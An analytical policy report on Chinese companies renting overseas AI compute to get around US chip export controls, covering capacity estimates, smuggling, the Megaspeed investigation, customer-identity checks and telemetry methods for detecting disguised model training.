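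Natixis, a French investment bank, ran into the same problem when it looked at data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. By its estimate, 32% of their live capacity has a known link to China, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026). If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. In other words, Natixis could not tell who was using nearly a third of the region's capacity. (Its figures cover data centres in general, including those without AI chips.)

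### Estimates of the likely amount

ChinaTalk's April article estimated the likely amount with a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation picked a value from the range the author had set for each uncertain quantity, added up the values, and repeated this many times to see which totals came up most often. The ranges covered clusters for ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, and data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. The largest single uncertainty was a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A final multiplier allowed for undiscovered rentals.

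The middle result was 1,026,000 H100-equivalents. It depends a good deal on the multiplier, which can only be a guess. ChinaTalk made separate estimates for the chips that China owned:

| Source of computing power | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
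| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

By this count, renting supplied 36% of China's computing power, more than any other source.

A colleague then checked the total in the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by estimating how much work Chinese AI systems do. Chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and similar uses would keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. If, as the article assumes, installed chips are busy 55% of the time, China needs 431,000 for this work, plus another 128,000 for training. The article also assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any given moment. Dividing the combined 559,000 by 20% gives about 2.8 million, the same total as before.

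The match depends on the 20% figure. Using 10% instead gives 5.6 million chips, and using 30% gives 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to allow for idle chips twice, because the 55% step had already added some. Dividing only the busy chips by 20%, with training counted as an average of 34,000 chips over the year, gives a total of about 1.4 million. That is less than the 1.8 million ChinaTalk thinks China owns, which would leave no need for rented chips. The demand for computing power therefore neither confirms nor refutes the rental estimate.

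By autumn, estimates of the amount rented had barely changed, but the estimated share had fallen. In October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put Chinese rentals in 2026 at 1 million H100-equivalents out of 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. That is about 22%. The institute expected 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027, or 32%, but it made that forecast before the remote-access rule. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports the institute's warning that rentals are hard to measure because neither the providers nor their Chinese customers say much about them.

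ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from 24 November, uses a new model to estimate that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's total computing power. It also looks at the chips that could train the most advanced models, which takes thousands of good chips in one place. Rented clusters make up a third of that group, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. In April, ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could do large-scale training on rented chips, because of the delay in sending data so far. The newer view makes more sense, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other and not with the customer.

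There is some physical evidence for totals of this size. In *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), Epoch AI tracks a data centre in Johor using satellite and drone images, company statements and a model of how much power the cooling equipment can support. It estimates the site held 282,000 H100-equivalents in April and 584,000 in October, though the October figure assumes buildings nearly complete in the spring opened on time. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown, but ChinaTalk thinks the tenants are probably Chinese, partly because DayOne, which runs the site, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with "a leading short-form video platform", presumably ByteDance.

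That one site gained about 300,000 H100-equivalents after April, but ChinaTalk's figure for rentals rose by less than 200,000 between April and November. The April figure probably included some clusters that were not yet running, or the new model uses stricter criteria. Either way, about a million rented H100-equivalents seems a fair estimate for 2026, though it could easily be wrong by half.

A million H100-equivalents is a lot of computing power for China but not much for the United States. The research firm SemiAnalysis had expected the large Chinese cloud companies to double their overseas leasing to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, ChinaTalk notes, while American data centres should have 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

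### Smuggled chips

Renting makes less difference to the controls if smugglers can supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which does not cover rentals, estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip smuggling. For the first, it added up the chips in every case where prosecutors or journalists had alleged that they left the legal supply chain, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered this total for allegations that may be false or exaggerated and raised it for undetected smuggling, arriving at about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year, and got about 700,000.

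The smuggling estimate depends most on how much goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The same list of cases implies eight times as much smuggling at 10% as at 80%. Two cases also account for nearly nine-tenths of the list. One is an American indictment over $2.5 billion of servers made by Super Micro, which has produced no convictions. The other involves the Singapore company Megaspeed, which denies diverting chips.

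Epoch AI's median is higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000 mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, Nvidia's newer and faster generation. Using Epoch AI's median in ChinaTalk's table lowers the rented share of computing power only from 36% to 34%. Renting was probably the larger channel by the spring of 2026, but the ranges overlap so much that smuggling could have been larger.

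Legal imports could still change the share of restricted computing that Chinese companies rent. BIS rates an H200 the same as an H100, so the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval equal about half of everything Chinese companies rent. ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without a decision, according to ChinaTalk. If BIS had approved them, the two companies would have gained about as much computing power as all of China rents.

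### The leases on public record

Reporters have published the number of chips for only some of the leases. The table counts each chip as 2.5 H100s, which assumes that all of them are B200s.

| Customer | Provider or place | Chips | H100-equivalents | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | 2,304 | 5,800 | Lawful as most lawyers read the rules; BIS's later reading may differ |
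| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | 2,304 | 5,800 | Same |
| Tencent (reported) | Datasection, Japan | 15,000 | 37,500 | Same |
| ByteDance | A cloud operator in Malaysia | 36,000 | 90,000 | Same |
| ByteDance | Oracle, Malaysia | Not public | Not public | Same |
| Tencent | Oracle, Southeast Asia | 100,000 | 250,000 | Oracle reportedly cancelled it before the new rule |
| Moonshot | A site in Thailand | Not public | Not public | China disputes the accusation |

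Without the cancelled lease, the known numbers add up to about 139,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of King's lower figure. Even the cautious estimates therefore depend mostly on a few very large sites, such as Oracle's for ByteDance, where outsiders have to guess the number of chips.

In May, Tan (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) described such leases as neither secret nor illegal. Under the 50 percent test that BIS announced six months later, INF Tech's lease may have been lawful if Indosat had many other customers in the same building, but leasing out a cluster built for one Chinese tenant would probably be unlawful. Natixis reports that deals in Japan are under review and that ByteDance's data centres in Finland might fall under the new rule.

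Tencent's lease from Oracle was reportedly worth $7 billion over five years. If that covers everything, the price was $1.60 per chip-hour, less than half the rate in the Sydney lease. Tencent doesn't seem to have had to pay extra for being Chinese. Before the autumn of 2026, a large customer may have had no reason to hide.

The facts about Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, are in dispute. The White House said that the company had used Blackwell chips at a site in Thailand. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that China's embassy called the accusations "entirely unfounded". The embassy was also answering a charge that Moonshot had copied the abilities of American models by training on their outputs, so it is unclear whether it meant to deny that Moonshot had used the Thai site. Even if Moonshot did use it, most lawyers thought at the time that renting a Blackwell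 in Thailand was legal. The White House would have a better case if someone had obtained the chips by deceiving the seller.

Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot later discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe to run its models for users. A cluster of 8,000 B200s is 24 times the new BIS threshold.

ChinaTalk reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, found signs in six leading models that their four Chinese developers had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If he is right, the developers must have rented the chips or bought smuggled ones, because Nvidia is not allowed to sell them to Chinese companies.

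### Black-market prices

Prices offer a way to judge the controls without counting chips. If smuggling were easy, competition among dealers would keep chip prices in China close to those elsewhere. In October, B300 equipment reportedly sold in China for $2.8 million, 4.7 times its price abroad. The markup was smaller in two of the earlier smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists. Buyers paid about $230 million for servers worth $180 million in one case (1.3 times the ordinary price) and about $103 million for servers worth $50 million in the other (2.1 times).

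The B300 equipment, which cost about $600,000 abroad, was probably a server with eight chips, since Indosat paid about $3 million for each of its racks of 72. A company that paid $2.8 million for eight B300s could have rented eight for a little over four years at the price Nebius charges customers without a contract, or for almost twelve years at the Sydney rate, which is longer than any chip stays useful. At these prices, anyone who could rent abroad had little reason to buy from a smuggler, except perhaps to keep sensitive work inside China.

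This is good evidence that the controls on sales make advanced chips scarce in China. It is weaker evidence about how many chips get in, because if buyers want millions, prices can stay high even when smugglers bring in hundreds of thousands. American policy is also not the only cause of high prices. H200 servers have become more expensive too, even though Washington now licenses their sale, and Beijing's hold on large shipments must explain part of that increase.

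Demand for weaker, legal chips points to the same shortage. Chinese customers have ordered more than 6 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card that complies with the controls. Nvidia could reportedly make about 3 million in 2027. The card moves data to and from memory at less than a fifth of the B300's speed.

Renting was becoming more expensive too, even before the rule. Under one proposal, according to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot would pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a customer from another country, because providers and their lenders feared a ban. The extra payment was small compared with the black-market premium, so until November a company that wanted Blackwells would normally have rented them.

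Closing the rental market could therefore also help smugglers. Earlier in November, as the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive made tighter controls more likely, traders in China began to stockpile restricted chips, according to Hindustan Times. Chinese companies may use smuggled chips to replace some of the computing power they lose abroad, though probably only a small part, since the chips sell for nearly five times the price.

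### Since the rule took effect

In the days before BIS acted, Chinese companies tried to reserve more Nvidia chips abroad. According to a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times, a major Chinese cloud provider debated whether to lock in capacity, and smaller AI developers considered approaching providers in Southeast Asia. It is unclear how many signed contracts before the rule came out.

No public figure yet shows that Chinese companies are renting less. Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so most of the rented machines are presumably still running for the same customers. The first effects have been on loans for new data centres. According to The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs*, some lenders are holding back on a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, whose Malaysian sites serve ByteDance. One bank has turned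 down a $372 million loan for a data centre that serves Alibaba, and several are reconsidering lending $480 million to Aolani, a cloud company that works for ByteDance.

Banks have good reason to be nervous, because Natixis cites a calculation that a cluster of B200s bought mostly with debt has to be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. A provider that loses a tenant with more than a fifth of the chips, and can't replace it, would start to lose money. Still, projects already under way are not expected to stop. According to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), a property consultant in Johor said that investors had become more selective but had not left.

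ChinaTalk estimated the rule's effect in months by modeling how much computing power China would have for advanced training with and without it. By the end of 2028, each 10% of rented computing power that the rule stops would delay China in reaching a given level of computing power by a little more than a month. The six months in the article's title therefore correspond to stopping somewhat more than half of the rentals. The delay in what Chinese models can do would probably be shorter, since developers can also learn from American models.

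The model's largest uncertainty is how much renting BIS will stop, which accounts for about half the spread in its results. BIS has not said how it will decide on licences, and ChinaTalk doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly now that Nvidia's board has brought Huang back. The exception for recommender systems could matter as much as licensing decisions or enforcement. If BIS let ByteDance use the exception for most of the chips it rents from DayOne, much of the largest known site could keep operating without a licence.

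## Whether providers can find out who the real customer is

BIS can license or refuse a rental only if someone recognises that a covered company is behind it. Until November 2026 most Chinese renters had little reason to hide their identity, so their open leases are poor evidence of how well providers would identify customers who did. Better evidence comes from the brokers of 2024, from the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, and from finance, where governments have required customer checks for decades.

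### Four layers of identity

A provider can try to identify the account holder, the company that signs the contract, the people who ultimately own that company, or whoever uses the computing power. These are all the same firm in a simple rental, but they differ when the real customer is disguised, so a provider that stops checking too early approves the wrong party.

| Layer | What a provider can examine | What can stay hidden |
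|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Identity document, payment details, network address | Whether somebody else uses the login |
| Contracting company | Registration papers, tax number, directors | Whom the company is acting for |
| Ultimate owner | Share registers, ownership charts, signed declarations | Nominees and private agreements |
| End user | Stated purpose, contracts with subtenants, pattern of use | Anyone who receives the results without touching the machines |

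The evidence gets weaker from one row to the next. Governments issue passports and company registrations, so a provider can compare the customer's copy with the official record. To trace ownership, the provider has to follow the shares from company to company, often through several countries, and one holding company in a place with closed records can end the search. Even a complete ownership chart may name only a nominee, who holds shares for another person under a private agreement. No office registers end users, so the provider has only the customer's word and whatever it can infer from the machines. The end user can also change the day after the customer signs.

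The customer checks that the US government proposed for American cloud companies in 2024 started near the top of the table. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* defined a customer as anyone who contracts with a provider to open or keep an account. By that definition, a reseller is the customer even when someone else uses the machines, which is presumably why the proposal also placed duties on foreign resellers. The remote-access rule depends on identifying the ultimate owner and the end user, the two harder layers.

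### What a chip seller has to collect

The National Law Review (2026) describes the rule's checks as "two layers deep", because a chip seller must also examine how the data centre checks its own customers. In May 2025, BIS had already advised exporters to look harder at data centres above 10 megawatts. The new licence threshold is 758 H100s, whose servers draw about one megawatt (95 servers at 10.2 kilowatts each). A tenant large enough to need a licence could therefore occupy a small part of a data centre that was below the 10-megawatt level in the earlier guidance.

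Legal 500 advises that a customer's name, a shipping address and a signed statement of use may no longer be enough. A seller may also need reliable information about who owns the customers, what they intend to compute and how the data centre divides its machines among them. Some exporters should already have had the ownership information. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the restriction on sales depends on the buyer's parent company, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) told exporters to analyse their buyers' ultimate ownership.

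In the Sydney lease, NowNaw Japan passes an ownership check if its main shareholder has no ties to China, even if Tencent will use every chip. The seller would discover the need for a licence only by asking whom NowNaw is renting for. BIS also restricts indirect access under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, but the seller has to rely on NowNaw to say who will use the chips, whereas it can check ownership in documents.

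The presumption BIS applies when a data centre stays silent also gives data centres an incentive to lie. A complete but false file does not trigger the presumption until someone notices, so an honest provider that admits it is unsure about one reseller could have more trouble buying chips than a dishonest one. Providers that lie risk prosecution and a place on the Entity List, but both depend on an investigator checking the file against other evidence.

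### Brokers and cryptocurrency in 2024

The best-known account of hidden renters, a *Wall Street Journal* report of August 2024, described brokers who found computing power abroad for Chinese AI developers. On some platforms, renters and providers used a "smart contract", an agreement recorded in a public digital ledger, which identified them only by strings of letters and numbers. Renters paid in cryptocurrency. Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner who had gone into this business, said even he might not know who the buyer was. Chinese developers often hid their identity further by renting through subsidiaries in Singapore or elsewhere.

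Aw evidently knew who the customer was in his own largest deal, because he told the reporter. With money from investors in Dubai and the United States, his company put more than 300 servers with H100s into a data centre in Brisbane in June 2024, and three weeks later a company in Beijing was using them. At the usual eight chips per server, this was about 2,400 H100s, three times the present threshold. His next project was a cluster for a Singapore company that he knew had a Chinese parent.

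The anonymous platforms mostly served start-ups with small applications. They pooled scattered machines, which generally could not train a large model. To serve larger customers, operators had to put many chips in one place, and they often did so with a particular customer in mind. There was at least one larger rental through an anonymous platform. A former employee of a Shanghai start-up said that his company obtained more than 400 H100 servers in California this way after Amazon refused to rent to it.

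Lawyers told the *Journal* that none of this broke the law, and Aw defended his customers by saying, "Legally speaking, they are Singapore companies." That defence no longer works for a large rental abroad, because what counts now is where the parent company has its headquarters. A provider that cannot name its customers will now also struggle to buy the next generation of chips, because it cannot satisfy the company selling them. The chips it already has are harder to control, because no sale depends on the provider naming its customers. The California rental would still fall outside the remote-access rule, which does not cover data centres in the United States.

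After 2024 the trade seems to have become more open, with ByteDance's subsidiaries and INF Tech leasing in their own names. The new rule may reverse that by giving large Chinese renters a reason to hide their identities, which they didn't have when renting was lawful.

### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case shows how long doubts about a very large customer can last. The company began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm with state investors, Shilov writes in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI processors*. In 2024 its chief executive, Alice Huang, committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips within a year. Megaspeed became one of Nvidia's cloud partners and its largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to LB.ua's *США проводять розслідування щодо сінгапурської компанії Megaspeed через чипи для Китаю* (2026).

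Megaspeed is now owned through Swiftdata, another Singapore company, and has a Malaysian subsidiary called Speedmatrix, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. Reuters found in Singapore filings that an Alibaba subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, had financed Speedmatrix, the Hindustan Times reports. A check that looked only at shareholders would miss this loan. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, Nvidia would have needed licences to sell it advanced chips from late 2023 onwards. In October 2025 Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

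The main allegation is that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Epoch AI quotes a count showing that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's machines, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. That leaves 50,000, or 37%, unaccounted for. Some of these chips could have been waiting for installation, so the gap does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

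The US government began investigating in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police then inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell' list*. She left Megaspeed in August.

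The no-sell listing may not have stopped the supply. The *New York Times* reported that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months, either from Nvidia or through others, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship to Megaspeed. If both accounts are right, the chips kept arriving while the seller doubted its customer and the government was investigating that customer.

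Accounts of the Commerce Department's inquiry also conflict. It stopped after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the agents in charge, and the case moved to the Justice Department, according to a *Times* account described in TNW's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia stepped in, NYT reports*. TNW could not verify that account. House Democrats have asked whether Nvidia influenced the inquiry. Nvidia replied that it talks to officials to provide information and ask for guidance, and BIS said that all its investigations follow the rules, according to Denar.mk's *Нови проблеми Nvidia*.

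On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, Apex and three other companies on the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. A listing is an administrative decision and does not establish that a company committed a crime. Alibaba called the listing of Apex, its subsidiary, a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and it has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

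The listing's effect is uncertain. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues it will change almost nothing for Nvidia's chips, because Commerce left out the designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, since a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and BIS will now refuse licences by default. BIS also had to name the seven companies individually. The Affiliates Rule, which would have covered their subsidiaries, is still suspended, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*. The listing would therefore not cover an eighth company with the same owner until BIS added it.

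In early December the criminal investigation was continuing, as were inquiries in Singapore and Malaysia. Malaysia's trade ministry said that Speedmatrix could import AI chips without a permit but had never received the export permit that Malaysia has required since July 2025. Customs officers are checking whether any chips left the country, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*.

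Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). He also publicly acknowledged for the first time that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to NPR's *Sen. Van Hollen on Nvidia scandal* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying when he said he had counted all of Megaspeed's chips, Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) shows. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, is due before the same committee on 17 December.

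Senators also questioned Huang about his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, who is not a relative. US officials reportedly suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies this, and the Justice Department has not reached a conclusion. Even if the suspicion is wrong, a customer check is less convincing when the head of the company performing it has a personal tie to the customer.

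Everyone involved knew Megaspeed's name, address and chief executive. It is still unclear who owns the company, who its users are and where its machines are. Megaspeed was itself a compute provider, so under the new rule it would compile the records about its tenants for its chip suppliers. Those records are of little use if the provider is a front, as investigators suspect Megaspeed is.

### What checks in finance have achieved

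The largest field test of such checks covered firms that set up companies for clients. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries, posing as customers who wanted a company that nobody could trace to them. International standards required the firms to identify such customers. In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all.

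A customer can also try several firms. If each reply had an independent 22% chance of demanding no documents, a customer who received five replies would have a 71% chance of finding at least one firm that demanded none (1 − 0.78^5). Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. When the researchers mentioned the rules and the penalties for breaking them, firms were no more careful, and when they offered to pay extra, firms asked for documents less often.

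The experiment is more than a decade old, and it measured replies to emails, not completed sales. It also tested small agents who had little to lose, while a cloud company that depends on Nvidia for its next shipment has a stronger reason to ask questions. Still, the result suggests that a determined renter can quite easily obtain a company to sign the contract, which would undermine any check that stops at that company.

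Ownership registers are an attempt to fix this. Britain opened a public one in 2016, where companies had to name the people who control them, but for years the registrar did little to verify the entries. The campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 listed owners under the age of two (*The Companies We Keep*, 2018). Disclosure still had some effect. After Scottish limited partnerships, which were popular with money launderers, also had to name their owners, new registrations fell to about 80% below their 2015 peak, though some users presumably switched to another kind of company. Britain has since given its registrar power to reject false information and made identity checks compulsory for directors and owners.

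The United States has moved the other way. It began collecting company owners' names for a national register in 2024 and exempted American companies in March 2025. The Treasury's financial-crime office, FinCEN, has also withdrawn a six-year-old plan to collect more identifying data on cross-border and cryptocurrency payments, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed changing when banks must collect information about the owners of business accounts, as WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) explains. BIS is therefore asking data centres in Malaysia to trace their customers' owners while FinCEN is revising the same duty for American banks.

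Many registers also omit anyone who holds less than a quarter of a company. Four Chinese investors with 20% each could own 80% of a firm without any of them appearing. The BIS note on customer checks, as The National Law Review quotes it, mentions no minimum share, so a provider that relied on a register could miss owners whom BIS expects it to find.

### At what size concealment becomes hard

A customer making a larger rental has to explain more to more people. The table uses the August 2026 price for a one-year contract, $2.80 per chip-hour, and counts only the power the servers draw.

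| H100s rented | Power | Rent for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 kilowatts | $0.2 million |
| 80 | 0.1 megawatts | $2 million |
| 758 (the BIS threshold) | 1 megawatt | $18.6 million |
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | $245 million |

A customer renting eight chips needs only an account and a way to pay, and may never speak to the provider. Renting 80 probably involves a salesperson, but thousands of ordinary firms could be the customer. At the threshold, the rent is high enough to justify a careful check, but a mid-sized start-up can afford it, so a well-prepared front company would not look strange.

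A customer renting several thousand chips faces more scrutiny. The contract runs for years, a lender may want to know who will pay, and the customer's engineers have to work with the provider's for months on the network and on failed parts. Few companies can credibly spend $245 million a year on computing, and one with no product and no revenue has to explain where the money comes from. Hiding the real customer from the provider itself therefore probably becomes hard somewhere between the threshold and 10,000 chips. This estimate is a judgement based on costs and contracts, and nobody has tested it. The leases reported in newspapers can't confirm or refute it, because a perfectly hidden lease would not have been reported.

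A deal's size does much less to expose the real customer when the provider is willing to hide them. Datasection appears to know who is behind NowNaw, and Aw knew about the company in Beijing. Megaspeed bought 136,000 chips, far too many to escape notice, yet after more than two years investigators still have not said publicly where all of them went. Several people probably know the truth about a large deal, but they also share in the profits, so a government may need a subpoena, a whistleblower or a worried lender to find out.

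The hardest front to detect may be a company that also has a genuine business. Suppose a Singapore developer with its own staff and products rents 5,000 chips, trains a model and passes a copy to a Chinese firm that paid for the work. Its documents are genuine, its owners are Singaporean, and its engineers can answer any technical question. BIS would want a licence, because the computing was "for" a covered company, but the evidence would be a side agreement and a payment that the provider has no right to see.

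### Audits and shared records

Simply comparing a buyer's orders with its premises would have exposed some of the worst cases. In the Super Micro case, American prosecutors allege that the buyer, a company in Southeast Asia, did not have the space to store or use the servers it ordered. Anyone who asked for its data-centre leases and power contracts could have noticed this. A count of installed machines revealed the gap at Megaspeed.

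However, inspections need to be repeated. Epoch AI describes a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company that was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, yet it lists the 2,400 chips among those allegedly diverted. Nvidia's newer Fleet Intelligence tracking could make a single visit less important, but neither tracking nor counting the machines identifies who is using them remotely. For rentals, an auditor would have to trace the money from the bank account that pays the rent and compare the provider's customer file with its billing records and support messages.

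Another weakness is that each company knows only about the customers it has refused itself, and shared records would help with this. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, at least officially, but the Commerce Department did not blacklist Megaspeed until 17 months later. In between, a server maker or data centre that checked only the public list would not have found Megaspeed on it. Megaspeed reportedly bought from Aivres, the server builder in the Jakarta deal, as well as from Nvidia. A confidential list of refused and suspected customers, open to chip sellers and large providers, could have warned such companies within days. The list would also harm any innocent firms on it, so they would need a way to challenge an entry.

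BIS already collects parts of a register. According to National Law Review, the monthly reports on shipments to American-owned data centres in the five higher-risk countries must also name the parties' ultimate parents, but these reports track chips, not the customers who rent access to them. The lists of remote users that BIS gets from exporters of H200s cover only sales to China. To find a company that rents under three names from three providers, BIS would need to combine all three providers' customer files. Under the remote-access rule, the data centres and their suppliers hold those files until BIS asks for them.

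## What encryption hides and what a provider can still measure

A dishonest renter can fill its customer file with false answers, but the provider also gets evidence from the machines. It supplies the electricity and network connection as well as the chips, so it learns a good deal about a job without reading any of it.

### What stays visible

Even if a customer encrypts its traffic, the provider knows how many chips the customer rents, how they are connected and how long the customer keeps them. It can also measure the power they draw and the volume of data that enters and leaves. The encryption doesn't cover payments or contracts. Heim and colleagues found in interviews that providers often collect such technical data already, to understand customers' computing jobs and improve the service. Some providers bill by the second, so their records can be very detailed.

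The customer's program on the rented machine has to work with unencrypted data. The provider runs the software underneath that program, so it could in principle read the data. Its terms of service normally forbid this unless the customer agrees, the law requires it or the machines need repair.

With confidential computing, the customer doesn't have to rely on the provider's promise not to look at its data, because the chip walls off part of its memory from the provider's software. Before sending anything, the customer gets a signed report from the chip listing the software it has loaded, and checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. If the signature is valid and the software is what the customer expected, the customer sends its code and data encrypted so that only the protected part of the chip can decrypt them. Nvidia's H100 and some AMD and Intel processors have this feature.

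The provider supplies the power and the network, so it can still meter both. The table combines ratings by Heim and colleagues with some inference about what the barrier leaves exposed.

| Signal | Ordinary rental with encrypted traffic | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Payment and contract | Visible | Visible |
| Number of chips, hours of use, connections between chips | Visible | Visible |
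| Power drawn | Visible | Visible |
| Volume and timing of network traffic | Visible | Visible |
| Activity counters on the chips | Visible with the right software | Depends on what the chip exposes |
| Code, data and model weights | Readable in principle, off limits by contract | Hidden |
| Purpose of the work | Only what the customer declares | Only what the customer declares or proves |

Heim and colleagues suggest that a developer could also use the same feature to prove to its provider or a regulator that it had run a certain safety test, or had not trained on certain data, without revealing anything else. ByteDance might use such a proof to show that its rented chips run only the recommender that BIS exempts. In 2024 these proofs were still a research project, and nobody had fully validated them in commercial use.

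### Telling training from other work

A provider that can't see a customer's code has to infer what the customer is doing. The simplest clue is the order itself, since someone who rents tens of thousands of chips with very fast links between them probably plans to train a large model. To make finer distinctions, researchers record signals from known jobs and train a program to recognise the patterns. Heim and colleagues cite a study that used data from more than 3,000 jobs at an MIT computing centre and reached 95% accuracy across ten types of AI model. They warn that laboratory jobs are more uniform than real customers' jobs, and that a 5% error rate may be far too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

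In April 2026 Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested the classifiers on customers who disguise their work, and that nobody had published how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) studied how to detect disguised training in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, each sampled once a second. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. The classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy and worked nearly as well on GPU models it had not learned from.

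They then went through five rounds of disguising training runs and retraining the classifier to recognise them. Against disguises it had not been trained on, the final version averaged about 92%. It did worst when the person hiding the training had studied an earlier version, detecting between 43% and 87% of those runs. Training spread over several chips matters more for policy, since nobody trains a leading model on one chip, and it was much easier to find even when disguised. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of it.

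Training is hard to hide partly because of the energy it uses. Working out how to adjust a model's weights takes about twice as much computing as processing the text, so training on a text takes about three times as much computing as only processing it. A developer can spread that energy use over time but can't avoid it.

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when few customers are training models. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the 30-second windows in which no training took place. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers who only run finished models and 10 who train without declaring it. Judging each customer on one window would produce about 31 false alarms and 10 true ones, so about three in four alarms would be wrong. Watching for longer would help, but some innocent jobs may look like training every time. An alarm therefore justifies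 questioning the customer, but probably not closing the account.

Both the accuracy and the false-alarm rate assume that the readings are genuine. A tenant normally can't alter the readings, because the provider controls the underlying machine. But a provider under suspicion, as Megaspeed is, could supply false ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested a sensor that an outside auditor could own. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

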